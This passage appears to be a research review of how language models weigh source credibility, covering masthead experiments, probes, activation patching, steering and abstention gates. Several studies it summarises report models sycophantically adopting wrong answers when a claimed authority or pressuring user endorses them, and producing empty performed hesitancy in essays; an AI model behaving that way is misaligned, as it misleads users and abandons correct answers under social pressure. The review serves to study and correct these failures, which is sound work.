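The first of three studies used impressive-sounding but meaningless New Age statements, such as one about "exploring the cosmos itself as an interface between faith and empathy". In earlier research across 24 countries, people found such statements more credible from a physicist than from a spiritual leader. Guan had each model rate the statements' credibility, both as itself and in the role of individual participants from that research. In ten of the twelve combinations, the model found the spiritual leader more credible, and in the other two there was almost no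 difference. When Guan replaced the New Age terms with physics terms, the models found the physicist more credible in ten of the twelve. The new statements were just as meaningless, so the models seem to have judged credibility by whether the wording suited the speaker. With only two statements of each kind, we can't tell how general this is.

The second study concerned evidential norms. People who held a religious or scientific belief without knowing the mechanism behind it heard a trusted expert call that mechanism "a mystery". On a seven-point scale, their confidence fell by 0.61 points for religious beliefs and 1.13 for scientific ones. When models answered in the role of the same people, confidence in the scientific beliefs fell by between 1.01 and 1.58 points, but confidence in the religious ones hardly changed. The models applied a stricter standard to science, as people do, but the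 difference between science and religion was larger.

In the third study, the source's reputation came from evidence in the prompt. Two inhabitants of an invented village, Oren and Teo, forecast the river's level each week, and the prompt included a log of 20 forecasts and outcomes. One of them was right 18 times and the other 10 times. The model then rated explanations of local events from 0 to 100. For example, a recurring summer fever might come from the goat pens or from the spirits of the burial ground. Guan measured the effect of the better record by subtracting each explanation's rating when the worse forecaster endorsed it from its rating when the better one did.

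Guan also ran a version in which the model plays a lifelong villager in a world where spirits exist:

| Model | New river forecasts | Natural causes | Spiritual causes | Natural causes, spirits exist | Spiritual causes, spirits exist |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 29.8 | 24.5 | 0.3 | 25.0 | 4.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 37.8 | 22.7 | −0.1 | 26.9 | 6.3 |
| GPT-5 | 19.3 | 20.2 | 3.5 | 25.9 | 9.2 |
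| DeepSeek-V3 | 29.2 | 30.3 | 5.8 | 13.1 | 4.8 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 41.1 | 18.2 | 1.9 | 14.8 | 18.4 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 15.5 | 3.3 | 0.0 | −0.6 | 4.4 |

All six models gave more weight to the better forecaster's claims about the river. Five of them also gave more weight to that forecaster's claims about natural causes of other events, but hardly any more to claims about spiritual causes.

Part of the gap could be arithmetic. If the better forecaster's word doubles the odds of any claim, an explanation the model rates 40% likely rises to 57%, while one it rates 4% likely rises only to 8%. The models initially rated the spiritual causes as very unlikely. In the version where spirits exist, the initial ratings were between 26 and 63 points, so they had plenty of room to rise. The gap closed for Qwen, which fits the arithmetical explanation, but it remained in the other four models that had shown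 it.

For these four, the limit on trust looks more like a reasonable judgement than an error. A good record at forecasting the river is evidence that someone observes the valley carefully. A careful observer might notice that people who live near the goats fall ill first, but it is unclear what the observer could learn about spirits. Guan points out that children also restrict their trust in an expert to the expert's own subject. One could equally question how far the models extended their trust to natural causes, since forecasting a river doesn't qualify someone to diagnose a fever. The village is invented and its illnesses have no true causes, so the experiment can't settle how much trust would be correct.

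The models' response to a forecaster's explanation is harder to defend. When the better forecaster credited the forecasts to a river spirit instead of a measuring post, all six models gave less weight to this person's claims about natural causes, although the log was the same. For Sonnet, the value of the better record fell from 22.9 points to 7.9. Some discount makes sense, because a person who is wrong about the source of their own success may be wrong about other causes. But for GPT-5 the value fell to −4.7, so it gave slightly less weight to the forecaster with 18 correct forecasts than to the one with 10. The test used only eight pairs of explanations, so this small negative value may be noise.

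In the world where spirits exist, Sonnet also gave the better record more weight on spiritual causes when the forecaster credited a spirit (14.4 points) than when the forecaster credited the measuring post (3.0 points). We would expect this from a model that considers what a track record is evidence of. No other model clearly did the same.

### Rhetoric and grounding in models' own writing

*Saying More Than They Know* (Bakhshi, 2026) tested whether the rhetoric in language models' essays exceeds the evidence they offer. The study compared 75 essays by human experts, 75 by human non-experts and 75 by four models, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. All the human essays predate November 2022, so they are unlikely to contain AI-generated text.

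A language model annotated every essay for three kinds of marker. *Rhetorical devices* include rhetorical questions and tricolons, which are groups of three parallel phrases. *Genuine epistemic markers* tie a claim to evidence or limit its strength, such as "may" or "some studies suggest". *Performed hesitancy* means phrases that sound uncertain without saying what the uncertainty is, such as a vague remark about complexity. Dividing each count by the number of sentences gives the densities r, g and p, which combine into a *form-meaning divergence* score:

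divergence = r × p / (g + 1)

The models' essays averaged 0.017 on this score, compared with 0.012 for the non-experts' essays and 0.009 for the experts'. The models used nearly twice as many tricolons as the experts (7.1 per essay against 3.7) but fewer than half as many rhetorical questions (2.3 against 5.6). The four models did not differ significantly from one another.

The models probably weren't more rhetorical than the experts overall, and most of the difference in their scores came from empty expressions of doubt. Such performed hesitancy was twice as common in the models' essays as in the experts' (0.114 per sentence against 0.057), while genuine markers were only slightly rarer (0.242 against 0.283). Putting these averages back into the score's formula gives roughly 0.19 rhetorical devices per sentence for the models and 0.20 for the experts. Bakhshi interprets the models' higher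 score more broadly, as rhetoric that exceeds its grounding.

The prompt's instruction to engage honestly with uncertainty may have encouraged these expressions. Bakhshi thinks it made the models hedge more genuinely, so that ordinary model output would score worse. But it could also have led them to add hedges of any kind, and the study has no essays written without the instruction. Bakhshi also did not systematically check the annotations against human judgements.

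The score also depends only on wording, so an essay that attributes its claims to invented studies would count as better grounded than one that states well-known facts without attribution. The Onion's rock article would also score higher because it quotes experts.

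## Causal experiments on source credibility inside models

*Brand-as-Memory* (Liao and Cao, 2026) is the most complete attempt to find out whether a model has an internal measure of an outlet's credibility and whether the model's verdicts depend on that measure. Liao and Cao showed pictures of news pages to vision-language models, which are language models that also accept images.

### Identical articles under eight mastheads

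Liao and Cao wrote six articles on uncontroversial subjects, such as a reservoir and a telescope, and produced a screenshot of each under the mastheads of eight outlets. They asked the model, "Is this a credible, trustworthy news source?" and compared its raw scores z for the two possible answers:

credibility = z(Yes) − z(No)

This difference is the *log-odds* of Yes over No. At 0 the two answers are equally likely, and at 2 Yes is about seven times as likely as No. The table gives the averages for the main model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, and compares its ranking with that of Media Bias/Fact Check, a website that rates how factual news outlets are.

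| Outlet | Credibility | Model's rank | Website's rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York Times | +6.32 | 1 | 2 |
| Reuters | +5.80 | 2 | 1 |
| The Guardian | +4.42 | 3 | 3 |
| BBC | +3.91 | 4 | 4 |
| Daily Mail | +1.48 | 5 | 7 |
| Daily Mirror | +1.06 | 6 | 6 |
| The Sun | −0.66 | 7 | 5 |
| National Enquirer | −4.59 | 8 | 8 |

The articles were the same, but their scores spanned 10.91 log-odds depending on the masthead. Yes was about 550 times as likely as No under the New York Times masthead, and No was about 100 times as likely as Yes under the National Enquirer's.

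The rank correlation with the website follows from the differences d between the two rankings:

ρ = 1 − 6 Σd² / (n(n² − 1)) = 1 − 60/504 = 0.88

This correlation is high, but most of it comes from separating the four reputable outlets from the four tabloids. A model that separated the two groups correctly but ordered the outlets within each group at random would average 0.76. The model did poorly among the tabloids. It rated the Daily Mail mildly credible and ranked it first of the four, while the website ranks it third. With only eight outlets, the 95% confidence interval for the correlation runs from 0.26 to 1.00. The website's ratings are also contested and centred on the English-speaking world, so an apparent error by the model could be an error in the ratings.

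These eight outlets are also very famous. *Profiling News Media for Factuality and Bias Using LLMs* (2025) cites an audit by Yang and Menczer that included non-English and satirical sources, in which ChatGPT's credibility ratings correlated with those of human experts at only 0.54.

Page design is a possible confounder, because the reputable outlets appeared on a broadsheet layout and the others on a tabloid layout. But without a masthead, the two layouts differed by only about 1 log-odds, compared with 5.79 between the two groups of outlets. The Daily Mail and the National Enquirer had the same layout and still differed by 6.07.

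The logo alone, without the printed name, also affected scores, with a range of 7.08. The BBC's logo scored higher than its printed name (+5.92 against +3.91), while the National Enquirer's logo lowered its score far less than its printed name did. The ranking hardly changed when Liao and Cao translated the articles into Spanish and Chinese. It also held on screenshots of seven real news sites, which partly answers the objection that the main pages were synthetic, although real pages differ in much more than the masthead.

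The wording of the question mattered more. Four alternative questions reduced the range to between 3.30 and 4.58, and the outlets' ranking on the question about trust correlated with their original ranking at only 0.48. So the log-odds are not a fixed quantity the model stores for each outlet.

### Where the verdict appears

Liao and Cao first tried to locate the signal by training linear probes to separate the reputable outlets from the tabloids. The probes scored perfectly at all 28 layers, including the first, where the model has barely begun to process the page. Liao and Cao then gave the outlets random labels, following Hewitt and Liang's control task, and the probes still averaged 64% accuracy. This showed that a probe could score partly by memorising names, so they rejected the perfect score as the result of a shortcut.

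The probe may have used layout as a shortcut as well as names, since each group of outlets had its own layout. This could explain why its accuracy stayed near its maximum on outlets left out of its training, whose names it couldn't have memorised.

Their second probe predicted the credibility score itself. They trained it on seven outlets, tested it on the eighth and repeated this for every outlet. This is harder because the probe has to place an unfamiliar outlet on a scale. Its R², which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for predictions no better than guessing the average, peaked at 0.79 in layer 19.

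They then used activation patching to test whether the model depends on this information. For a patch at layer l from a donor page d to a recipient page r, always at the last token, the transfer is

T(l) = [credibility of r after patching − credibility of r] / [credibility of d − credibility of r]

T is 0 if the patch does nothing and 1 if the recipient page gets the donor's score. The donor was a Daily Mail page and the recipient was a National Enquirer page with the same article and layout. Using the averages above, their scores differ by 1.48 − (−4.59) = 6.07. At layer 19, T was 0.37, so the patched score would be about −4.59 + 0.37 × 6.07 = −2.34.

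| Layer | Transfer T | Approximate score of the National Enquirer page |
|---|---|---|
| 18 | 0.05 | −4.29 |
| 19 | 0.37 | −2.34 |
| 20 | 0.54 | −1.31 |
| 21 | 0.85 | +0.57 |
| 28 | 1.00 | +1.48 |

The answer changed from No to Yes between layers 19 and 21. InternVL3-8B, a model from another family, showed a similar rise about two thirds of the way through its layers.

Liao and Cao conclude that the model forms its credibility judgement in these layers. But they patched only the last token, where the model produces its answer, so the judgement might form earlier, at the masthead's token positions, and reach the last token around layer 19. The exact layer also depends on which pages are compared. In a later test with other pages, the transfer was already 0.46 at layer 18. *A Mechanistic Lens on Semantic Conflicts* (2026) repeats a general warning that patching shows a causal contribution under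 one particular setup and does not fully explain how a model works. *Weight Patching* (2026) adds that a module whose activations matter need not be the one that implements the ability.

Liao and Cao also trained a sparse autoencoder on layer 20, with 28,672 features of which 32 could be active at once. One feature was active on the New York Times, Reuters and the BBC, and another on the National Enquirer, The Sun and the Daily Mirror. Adding the second feature to New York Times pages lowered their score by 3.63, and adding the first to National Enquirer pages raised theirs by 1.62. Neither change was large enough to reverse the answer. Similar features appeared in all five autoencoders they trained from different random starting points.

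The features help because they link the credibility signal to recognisable groups of outlets and show that changing the signal changes the score. They don't locate the signal more precisely, because it was spread over many features.

### When the outlet and the evidence disagree

To compare the influence of an outlet's name with that of an article's content, Liao and Cao wrote two versions of each article with the same facts and nearly the same length. The well-sourced version used named attributions and public records. The badly sourced one used sensational framing and phrases such as "sources say".

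| | Well sourced | Badly sourced |
|---|---|---|
| Reputable outlet | +4.87 | +1.58 |
| Tabloid | −1.00 | −4.21 |

The masthead determined the model's answer in both mixed cases. The model rated the reputable outlet credible despite bad sourcing, and the tabloid not credible despite good sourcing.

A regression summarises the table with two standardised weights, one for the outlet and one for the evidence. Because each factor has two equally common values, each weight is half the difference between two averages. Reputable outlets average 3.23 and tabloids −2.61, so the outlet's weight is 2.92. The same calculation on the columns gives the evidence a weight of 1.62. The outlet's weight is about 1.8 times that of the evidence (95% confidence interval 1.41 to 2.36).

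This ratio depends heavily on the choice of outlets. Better sourcing raised the score by about 3.25 on average, while the scores for the BBC and the Daily Mail differed by only 2.43 in the first experiment. If the comparison had used those two outlets, the evidence would probably have had more effect than the outlet.

When Liao and Cao asked the model, "Does this article cite specific named sources, records, or figures?", its answer depended on the evidence (weight 4.71) and hardly at all on the outlet (−0.13). They conclude that the model can detect the evidence but relies on the outlet when it judges credibility.

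The wording of the main question weakens this conclusion, because it is about whether the page is a credible news *source*, not whether the article is credible. Someone who sees one badly sourced article in the New York Times can still reasonably answer Yes. The experiment would be more convincing if the question had been whether the article's main claim is likely to be true.

Patching between layers 19 and 21 transferred the effects of a change of outlet and a change of evidence about equally well (0.76 and 0.75). Liao and Cao infer that both go through the same pathway and that the outlet outweighs the evidence because its signal is larger. The similar transfer shows that the two signals reach the last token at about the same depth, but they could still lie along different directions there.

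### Other cues and other models

Liao and Cao turned this test into a benchmark called CueTrust. Its *Source-Override Index* is the weight of a cue divided by the weight of the evidence, so a value above 1 means that the cue counts for more. They measured it for five cues in seven models:

| Model | Outlet | Web address | Layout | Byline | Quoted authority |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 3.44 | 1.93 | 0.37 | 0.05 | 0.16 |
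| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 1.79 | 1.49 | 0.28 | 0.06 | 0.10 |
| InternVL3-2B | 1.27 | 0.24 | 1.12 | 0.09 | 0.03 |
| InternVL3-8B | 1.64 | 1.33 | 0.78 | 0.28 | 0.07 |
| InternVL3-14B | 1.34 | 3.13 | 0.21 | 0.55 | 0.07 |
| LLaVA-OV-7B | 0.92 | 0.64 | 0.94 | 0.05 | 0.09 |
| SmolVLM-2B | 0.44 | 0.06 | 0.24 | 0.36 | 0.12 |

The outlet outweighed the evidence in five models, and the web address did so in four. Bylines and quoted authorities never did, which suggests that the models respond to the publisher's identity and not to just any sign of authority.

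However, the cues weren't equally strong. The web addresses were from the New York Times and InfoWars, a conspiracy site. The bylines were for Bob Woodward, a famous reporter, and an unnamed contributor. A writer known for fabrication would have been a fairer match for InfoWars than an unnamed one.

Liao and Cao also report that larger models separate the outlets more widely, with scores spanning a range of 0.77 in the smallest model and 12.89 in the largest. But they note that raw scores are not comparable between models, and the same is true of ranges of raw scores. The index is comparable because it is a ratio within one model, and for the outlet cue it does not increase steadily with size.

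### Steering compared with a plain instruction

If the low-credibility feature makes the model trust a source less, adding it to pages from reputable outlets should reduce the advantage those pages get from the outlet's name. Liao and Cao tested this and compared it with a prompt that told the model to ignore the publisher and weigh only the article's evidence.

| | No intervention | Steering | Instruction |
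|---|---|---|---|
| Reputable outlet, badly sourced article | +1.58 | −0.76 | −6.67 |
| Its lead over a tabloid with the same article | 5.79 | 3.44 | 0.65 |
| Gain from better sourcing, reputable outlets | 3.29 | about 2.5 | 8.02 |

Steering cut the reputable outlets' lead by 41%, and the instruction by 89%. The instruction also made the model more sensitive to the evidence, while steering made it somewhat less so. Khan and colleagues found that telling models not to favour any source did little. This instruction may have worked better because it also gave the model something else to judge by, and the two versions of the article differed in their sourcing.

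Liao and Cao say the advantage of steering is that it gives fine control without relying on the model to follow instructions. They call it selective because the tabloid scores stayed the same, but they steered only the reputable outlets' pages. A deployed system would first have to identify which outlets are reputable.

Liao and Cao also applied the direction unchanged to pages from four outlets outside the original eight (NPR, the Associated Press, Al Jazeera and PBS NewsHour), and each unit of steering lowered credibility by 61% as much as before. This is good evidence of a general credibility direction, but it also shows the method's main weakness, which is that the direction lowers trust in every outlet it is applied to and cannot correct the Daily Mail's score relative to the Daily Mirror's.

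The experiment also doesn't show that either intervention made the model's judgements more accurate. Both versions of each article state the same facts, so a lower score for the badly sourced version is not necessarily closer to the truth.

### What probes for perceived trustworthiness measure

Yeo, Churina and Jaidka (2026), in *Do You Trust Me?*, looked for a related signal in the text models Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Mistral 7B. They used 1,400 people's accounts of their experiences with products. Readers had rated on a five-point scale how trustworthy each account seemed, and the researchers counted ratings of 3 or more as high and the rest as low.

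They trained a separate linear probe on each *attention head*, one of the parallel units that make up an attention layer. The best probes were right 66.5% of the time for Llama, 61.8% for Qwen and 66.9% for Mistral. Training the models further on the ratings improved the probes slightly at some layers but didn't change where the signal was strongest.

These scores are modest, and choosing the best head inflates them. Llama has 1,024 heads, and the test set contained only about 280 accounts. If high and low ratings were equally common, the best of 1,024 independent probes with no real signal would score about 60% by chance. Probes on the residual stream did at least as well, so there is probably some signal, but it is weak. The prompt had also told the models to judge trustworthiness, so the probes may have detected an answer the model was already computing.

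The labels measure whether a stranger's account seemed sincere to a reader, who usually couldn't check whether the product had broken. A skilled fake review should therefore get a high label. The probes concern the impression a text makes, whereas Liao and Cao's experiment concerns the reputation of a named publisher. Neither kind of label records whether the text is true.

### Text-only studies of authority

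No text-only study appears to have traced the reputations of real news outlets through a model's layers in this way. *Whose Facts Win?* (2026) found a consistent ranking of source types in 13 text models, but it examined only their outputs. *Which Knowledge Should LLMs Trust?* (Lou, Hu and colleagues, 2026) steered models between relying on their prompt and relying on their memory, rather than between good and bad sources. The closest experiments concern claims of authority.

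Kumar and Chopra (2026), in *Authority Bias in Language Models*, gave models trivia questions with a wrong answer attributed either to "the verified source" or to a user who claimed expertise. The source's note overturned 45% to 88% of previously correct answers in seven of eight models. The researchers then computed one direction for each kind of endorsement, by subtracting the average activation without an endorsement from the average with one. Removing a direction changed how often the model followed the wrong answer, in percentage points:

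| Model | Direction removed | Answer from the source | Answer from the user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 | Source | −69.6 | −16.8 |
| Qwen3.5 | User | −10.8 | −41.6 |
| GPT-OSS | Source | −77.5 | +8.4 |
| GPT-OSS | User | −9.4 | −16.1 |
| OLMo-3.1 | Source | −64.3 | −37.2 |
| OLMo-3.1 | User | 0.0 | −33.8 |

The source and user directions had a cosine similarity of at least 0.90, yet removing one had clearly different effects from removing the other. The difference was less clear in OLMo-3.1, where removing the source direction reduced agreement with the user slightly more than removing the user direction did. In a second test, Kumar and Chopra left the prompt unchanged and shifted the activations on the endorsement from "source" towards "user". This closed 55% to 61% of the gap between the two kinds of endorsement.

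This is strong causal evidence that these models respond to who is said to have made a claim. It doesn't show that they represent reliability, because the prompt names no source and gives no reason to believe anyone verified anything. Kumar and Chopra also didn't test whether the models could still benefit from correct sources after the intervention, so removing the direction might make the models ignore good information too.

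Joswin, Medicherla and Mammen (2026), in *A Mechanistic View of Authority Hierarchy in LLM Sycophancy*, varied the rank of the person who suggested a wrong answer. On medical exam questions, a hint from a first-year student lowered accuracy the least and one from a board-certified physician lowered it the most, to 15% in Llama-3.1-8B, 29% in Qwen3-8B and 34% in Gemma-2-9B. The hinted answer overtook the correct one at layer 17 in Llama, 28 in Gemma and 29 in Qwen.

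For each question, the researchers subtracted the activations without a hint from those with the physician's hint. Adding this difference when there was no hint reproduced 63% to 82% of the changed answers. Adding the average difference over all questions reproduced at most 7%, no better than a random vector. The researchers conclude that there is no general "trust more" direction, which seems to conflict with Kumar and Chopra's result.

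The difference may arise because the researchers measured activations at different positions in the text, though nobody has tested this explanation. Joswin and colleagues used the last token, where the model is about to give a letter from A to D. The change in activations there largely encodes a switch from one letter to another, and such switches cancel out when averaged over many questions. Kumar and Chopra computed their directions from activations at or near the endorsement, where a more general signal could survive averaging.

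Joswin and colleagues also claim that the physician's hint erases the correct answer, because probes trained without hints fail on the questions where the model changed its answer. But those probes may have learned to detect the answer the model is about to give, which is wrong after a successful hint. They would then fail even if the model still represented the correct answer, much as Jayabahu's ally-trained probe failed with rivals.

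Models also respond to writing that merely sounds rigorous. In *Trust, but Don't Verify* (Pradhan and Goley, 2026), four sources in a workplace chat estimate a figure such as customer retention, and one disagrees with the rest. A plausible description of method moved the models towards the dissenter's estimate, and valid statistics moved them further. Impossible statistics, such as a confidence interval only 0.06 percentage points wide from a sample of 2,400, had about 74% of the additional effect of valid ones.

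Pradhan and Goley trained probes in one field, such as marketing, and tested them in another. Probes that distinguished appropriate methods from irrelevant jargon scored 0.83 in a Qwen model and 0.92 in an OLMo model, where 0.5 is chance. Probes for whether the numbers were possible scored 0.52 and 0.56, though they worked well when the model saw the claim on its own. The researchers then scrambled the tokens that presented the evidence and restored them one layer at a time. The model's estimate recovered in nearly the same way whether the statistics were valid or impossible.

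So these models use a signal for whether text has the *register* of careful analysis, but their signal for whether the analysis makes sense disappears when several sources compete. This is relevant to Liao and Cao's badly sourced articles, which differed from the good ones only in wording. Their model could recognise the language of good sourcing, but the test didn't require it to check whether the named sources existed.

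### When deferring to an outlet is rational

Liao and Cao think most of the model's preference for reputable outlets is warranted. Readers can rarely check a report themselves, and an outlet that has usually been right is more likely to be right again. *A model of rational interlocutors* (2026) cites an experiment in which children from about age four already used a speaker's past accuracy to decide whom to believe.

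Bayes' rule shows how an outlet's record should combine with the evidence in an article:

odds that the report is true = odds from the outlet's record × strength of the article's evidence

Suppose that 98% of one outlet's reports are true (odds of 49 to 1) and 60% of another's are (odds of 1.5 to 1). Suppose also that good sourcing is five times as common in true reports as in false ones, and bad sourcing five times as common in false reports as in true ones. A badly sourced report from the first outlet then has odds of 9.8 to 1, or a 91% chance of being true, and a well-sourced report from the second has odds of 7.5 to 1, or an 88% chance. It is therefore rational to believe the first outlet's report despite its bad sourcing, and the second outlet's report because of its good sourcing.

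Multiplication becomes addition on a logarithmic scale, and Liao and Cao's model did roughly add the influences of the outlet and the sourcing. Better sourcing raised the score by 3.29 for reputable outlets and 3.21 for tabloids. Bayes' rule requires this additive form, so it isn't an error in itself that the outlet sometimes outweighs the sourcing. Any error would be in how much the outlet contributes. To measure that, researchers would need to use real articles of known accuracy and ask about the article rather than the publisher.

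Experiments that use only wrong endorsements also make deference look worse than it is. Mammen, Joswin and Venkitachalam (2026), in *Who Endorsed It?*, tested both kinds. On medical questions that a small DeepSeek model answered correctly 54% of the time, a physician's correct endorsement raised accuracy by 38.1 percentage points and an incorrect one lowered it by 35.6. If the physician is right with probability p, the average effect is

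38.1p − 35.6(1 − p)

which is positive whenever p is above about 0.48. With a physician who is right 90% of the time, the model would gain about 31 points.

Models can also defer too little to sources with better records. *What Counts as Evidence?* (Zhang, Jiang and Lu, 2026) reports that Qwen3.8-27B identified the source with the better record 99.5% of the time, yet swapping the two sources' records didn't change its choices at all.

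The case for deference holds only if the outlet really published the report and the report is of the kind that earned the outlet its reputation. Anyone can copy a masthead into an image, and the model cannot verify that it is genuine. A good record on geology would not have been evidence that the rock joke ResFrac reposted was true.

A useful correction would therefore have to reduce misplaced trust while preserving justified trust. In *Resist and Update*, Yang and Yeung (2026) tested for both by having a user disagree with the model and stating in the prompt how reliable the user was. Qwen2.5-7B changed its answer 60% of the time when the user was reliable and 54% of the time when the user was no more accurate than a coin toss. Steering along a fixed direction did poorly on both goals, scoring 0.53 for resisting mere pressure and 0.57 for accepting real evidence, where 1 is perfect.

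Their own method scored 1.00 on both. It runs the model a second time on a version of the prompt without the pressure, then copies the relevant activations into the original run. This requires first separating the pressure from the evidence, which is easy when the pressure is an insistent sentence that can be deleted. It is harder with a newspaper's name, which can both cause undue deference and be real evidence about the report.

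## Attempts to make answers more trustworthy by using internal signals

If a model's activations carry a signal about the quality of an answer or its sources, a developer can use it in three ways. *Steering* changes the activations while the model writes. *Gating* shows the user either the unchanged answer or an "I don't know", depending on the signal. *Document weighting* changes which pages reach the model.

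| Use | What the system changes | What the signal usually concerns |
|---|---|---|
| Steering | The model's activations | Whether the answer is true, or whether a given text supports it |
| Gating | Whether the user gets an answer | Whether the answer is correct |
| Document weighting | Which documents the model reads | Whether the source is reliable |

Most published work uses a signal for correctness, and hardly any uses one for genre. A perfect correctness signal would have flagged Google's rock advice, for example, because the advice was false. A signal for whether the source supports the answer would have missed it, because the summary agreed with the page it came from. A signal for source reliability might also have missed it, because the page was on a geological company's site. A genre signal would have flagged it only if it identified the reposted article as satire.

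### Steering towards true or supported answers

In the best-known early success, *Inference-Time Intervention*, Li, Patel and colleagues (2023) learned directions associated with truthful answers in a small number of attention heads, then shifted the activations along them while the model wrote. This raised the truthfulness of Alpaca's answers on TruthfulQA from 32.5% to 65.1%. They found a trade-off between truthfulness and helpfulness, which they managed by adjusting the strength of the shift. TruthfulQA counts "I have no comment" as a truthful answer, so a model can improve its score by declining to answer.

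The later *A Single Direction of Truth* (O'Neill, Chalnev and colleagues, 2025) used a different signal, which concerns whether a given text supports a sentence. A model read a document and a continuation written by another model, and a linear probe used the first model's activations at the final full stop. For news, the continuation was a summary in which one sentence was either accurate or contained an invented detail. For stories, it was an ending that either fitted the plot or contradicted it, as when a bald character goes for a haircut.

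The probe's F1 was 0.97 on BBC articles and 0.99 on articles from CNN and the Daily Mail, but only 0.75 on the stories. On the stories, it still beat two simpler detectors, one that measured overlap in wording (0.66) and one that looked for new names (0.55).

The errors in the news and the stories also differ in kind, so the gap doesn't show that the probe has trouble with fiction as such. An invented detail often brings in words that the article lacks, whereas the haircut is wrong only because of a fact several sentences earlier. Unfamiliar text may also explain part of the gap. When the researchers trained the model further on 1,000 correct story endings and refitted the probe, its score rose from 0.75 to 0.89.

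They then tried steering. While Gemma-2-2B summarised news articles, they added the probe's direction once, at the start of the summary, at strengths from −60 to +60. GPT-4.1 judged whether each of 128 summaries per strength contained unsupported content:

| Strength | Summaries with unsupported content | Repetitive summaries |
|---|---|---|
| +60 | 86% | under 5% |
| −60 | 35% | 84% |

The direction clearly affects what the model writes, but repetitive summaries aren't an improvement. The researchers had also run the probe on a million passages of ordinary text, and the lowest-scoring passages were consistently repetitive. The direction may therefore partly measure how much new material a text introduces. A model that avoids anything new will invent less but also write poor summaries.

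### Errors that steering did not correct

Twenty-nine ways of steering failed in Liu's medical study, even though its design gave steering a good chance of success. Llama-3.1-8B answered 10,178 exam questions ten times each. Liu looked for questions that the model got right at least six times, and called its wrong answers to them "overthinking". The model could evidently answer these questions correctly, so steering didn't have to supply missing knowledge.

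The table shows how several interventions changed accuracy on the 1,273 test questions:

| Intervention | Change in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Steering against the specific kind of error | −0.2 |
| The same at three layers | +0.2 |
| The same at five layers | −1.6 |
| Steering along the direction common to all errors | −12.1 |
| Erasing the overthinking direction | −3.6 |
| Erasing a random direction (average of ten) | +0.3 |
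| A small neural network that adjusts the activations | +2.8 |
| Majority vote over ten answers | +7.4 |

The steering was strong enough to change between 38% and 56% of the answers in the three conditions that Liu examined more closely, but the changes did more harm than good. The code also worked, since the same method steered the model towards refusing requests.

Liu reports that about 88% of the overthinking direction coincides with a general direction that separates correct from incorrect answers, compared with almost none of the refusal direction. Liu presents this as evidence that the error signal is entangled with the model's reasoning, but acknowledges that the data can't exclude another explanation, that the overthinking direction is a necessary part of correct reasoning.

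A probe that read the activations just before the answer began barely detected overthinking (54.4%, where chance is 50%), while the probe on finished answers did better. The signal seems to develop as the model reasons, so it may appear too late to prevent the error.

The neural network corrected 140 answers but made 104 correct ones wrong, for a net gain of 36. This gain suggests that the problem lies partly in using a fixed direction. The majority vote did much better without changing the activations, although it uses ten times as much computation.

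*Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) gives a more general reason why refusal is easier to work with than correctness. Whether the model refuses is determined by its own computation, so its activations must encode this, but correctness depends on how the answer relates to the world, which the model need not represent.

Steering can also change how willing a model is to answer. *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models* (2026) cites work in which intervening on a few neurons made a model ask for clarification instead of answering. *Not One Belief* (2026) reports that steering Gemma models along a direction for stated confidence changed how often they abstained. But across several models, stated confidence predicted the decision to abstain better than it predicted correctness. Such steering may therefore make a model more cautious in general without making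 it better at choosing which answers to withhold.

### No direct test of steering by genre

None of these studies steered a feature for genre or evidential norms and then measured whether factual answers improved. Liao and Cao didn't check whether their masthead steering made the model's verdicts more accurate, and putting a trivia site's web address in the prompt doesn't steer an internal feature.

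Wang and colleagues came closest when they found that adding a sarcasm latent to GPT-4o increased its factual errors. Subtracting the latent might not reduce errors in ordinary use, because it is probably barely active when the model answers a sincere question.

Subtracting satire features from a model's activations on the rock article's tokens could show whether the model uses those features when it reads. To test whether the features are useful, researchers could pair a satirical page with a serious one and strengthen the features on the satirical page. They would count how often the model repeats the joke and how often it still uses the serious page correctly, then compare these counts with those from steering along a random direction and from adding a plain note that the page is satire. The test should include long conversations, because Lampinen and colleagues found that the same steering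 can have opposite effects in different conversations.

### Deciding when to answer

A gate filters answers without altering the model's computation, so entanglement isn't a problem. Liu used a correctness probe to keep the 60% of answers it rated highest, and 72.3% of those were correct, a gain of 5.5 points. The model's stated confidence separated right from wrong answers about as well as the probe did (0.635 for stated confidence and 0.610 for the probe, where 0.5 is chance). But asking the model for its confidence also changed its answers and lowered accuracy by 5.7 points.

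A gate is more complicated when the model has retrieved a document, because the answer could come from the document or from the model's memory. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Trust or Abstain?*, built a system called SABER that estimates the reliability of each separately:

1. The model reads the question alone, and the system records its activations.
2. The model writes three lines of reasoning from memory and three from the document.
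3. The model rereads each line of reasoning with a prompt to evaluate it, and the system averages the activations for each source.
4. Two small classifiers estimate the probability that the answer from memory is correct and the probability that the answer from the document is correct.
5. The system gives the answer with the higher probability, or "I don't know" if both are below 0.5.

The researchers trained the classifiers on questions for which they knew whether each answer was correct. They then scored the system by giving it one point for a correct answer, minus one for a wrong answer and zero for abstaining, which comes to

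score = share of questions answered × (1 − 2 × error rate among answers)

These are the results for Llama-3.1-8B, with scores out of 100:

| Method | Questions answered | Errors among answers | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Document in the prompt, "I don't know" allowed | 72.9% | 36.4% | 19.8 |
| Best prompt for judging the sources | 59.8% | 28.8% | 25.4 |
| SABER | 65.0% | 16.2% | 43.9 |

SABER answered more questions than the best prompt and made far fewer errors. It also had the highest score on the other three models tested. Most of its advantage came from activations recorded after the model had reasoned, rather than from activations on the question alone.

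SABER's signal is about whether an answer is correct, though the system appears to choose between sources. It would reject a satirical page only if the resulting answer looked wrong, and it could accept a good answer from a bad page. The comparison with prompts also somewhat favours SABER, because its classifiers learned from labelled examples in the same collection of datasets and the prompts had no such training. The researchers compared SABER's accuracy with that of a method based on the model's word probabilities, but left that method out of the abstention test.

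### Do the activations know more than the answer?

The missing comparison matters because a model's output already contains information about its confidence. Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026) made this comparison in *Do Hidden States Know More Than the Model Says?*, using 12 models with 1.2 to 14.8 billion parameters. They used 50 labelled questions to find the average difference between the activations for correct and incorrect answers. They then used this difference to pick answers to new multiple-choice questions, and compared those picks with the model's own choice among the lettered options.

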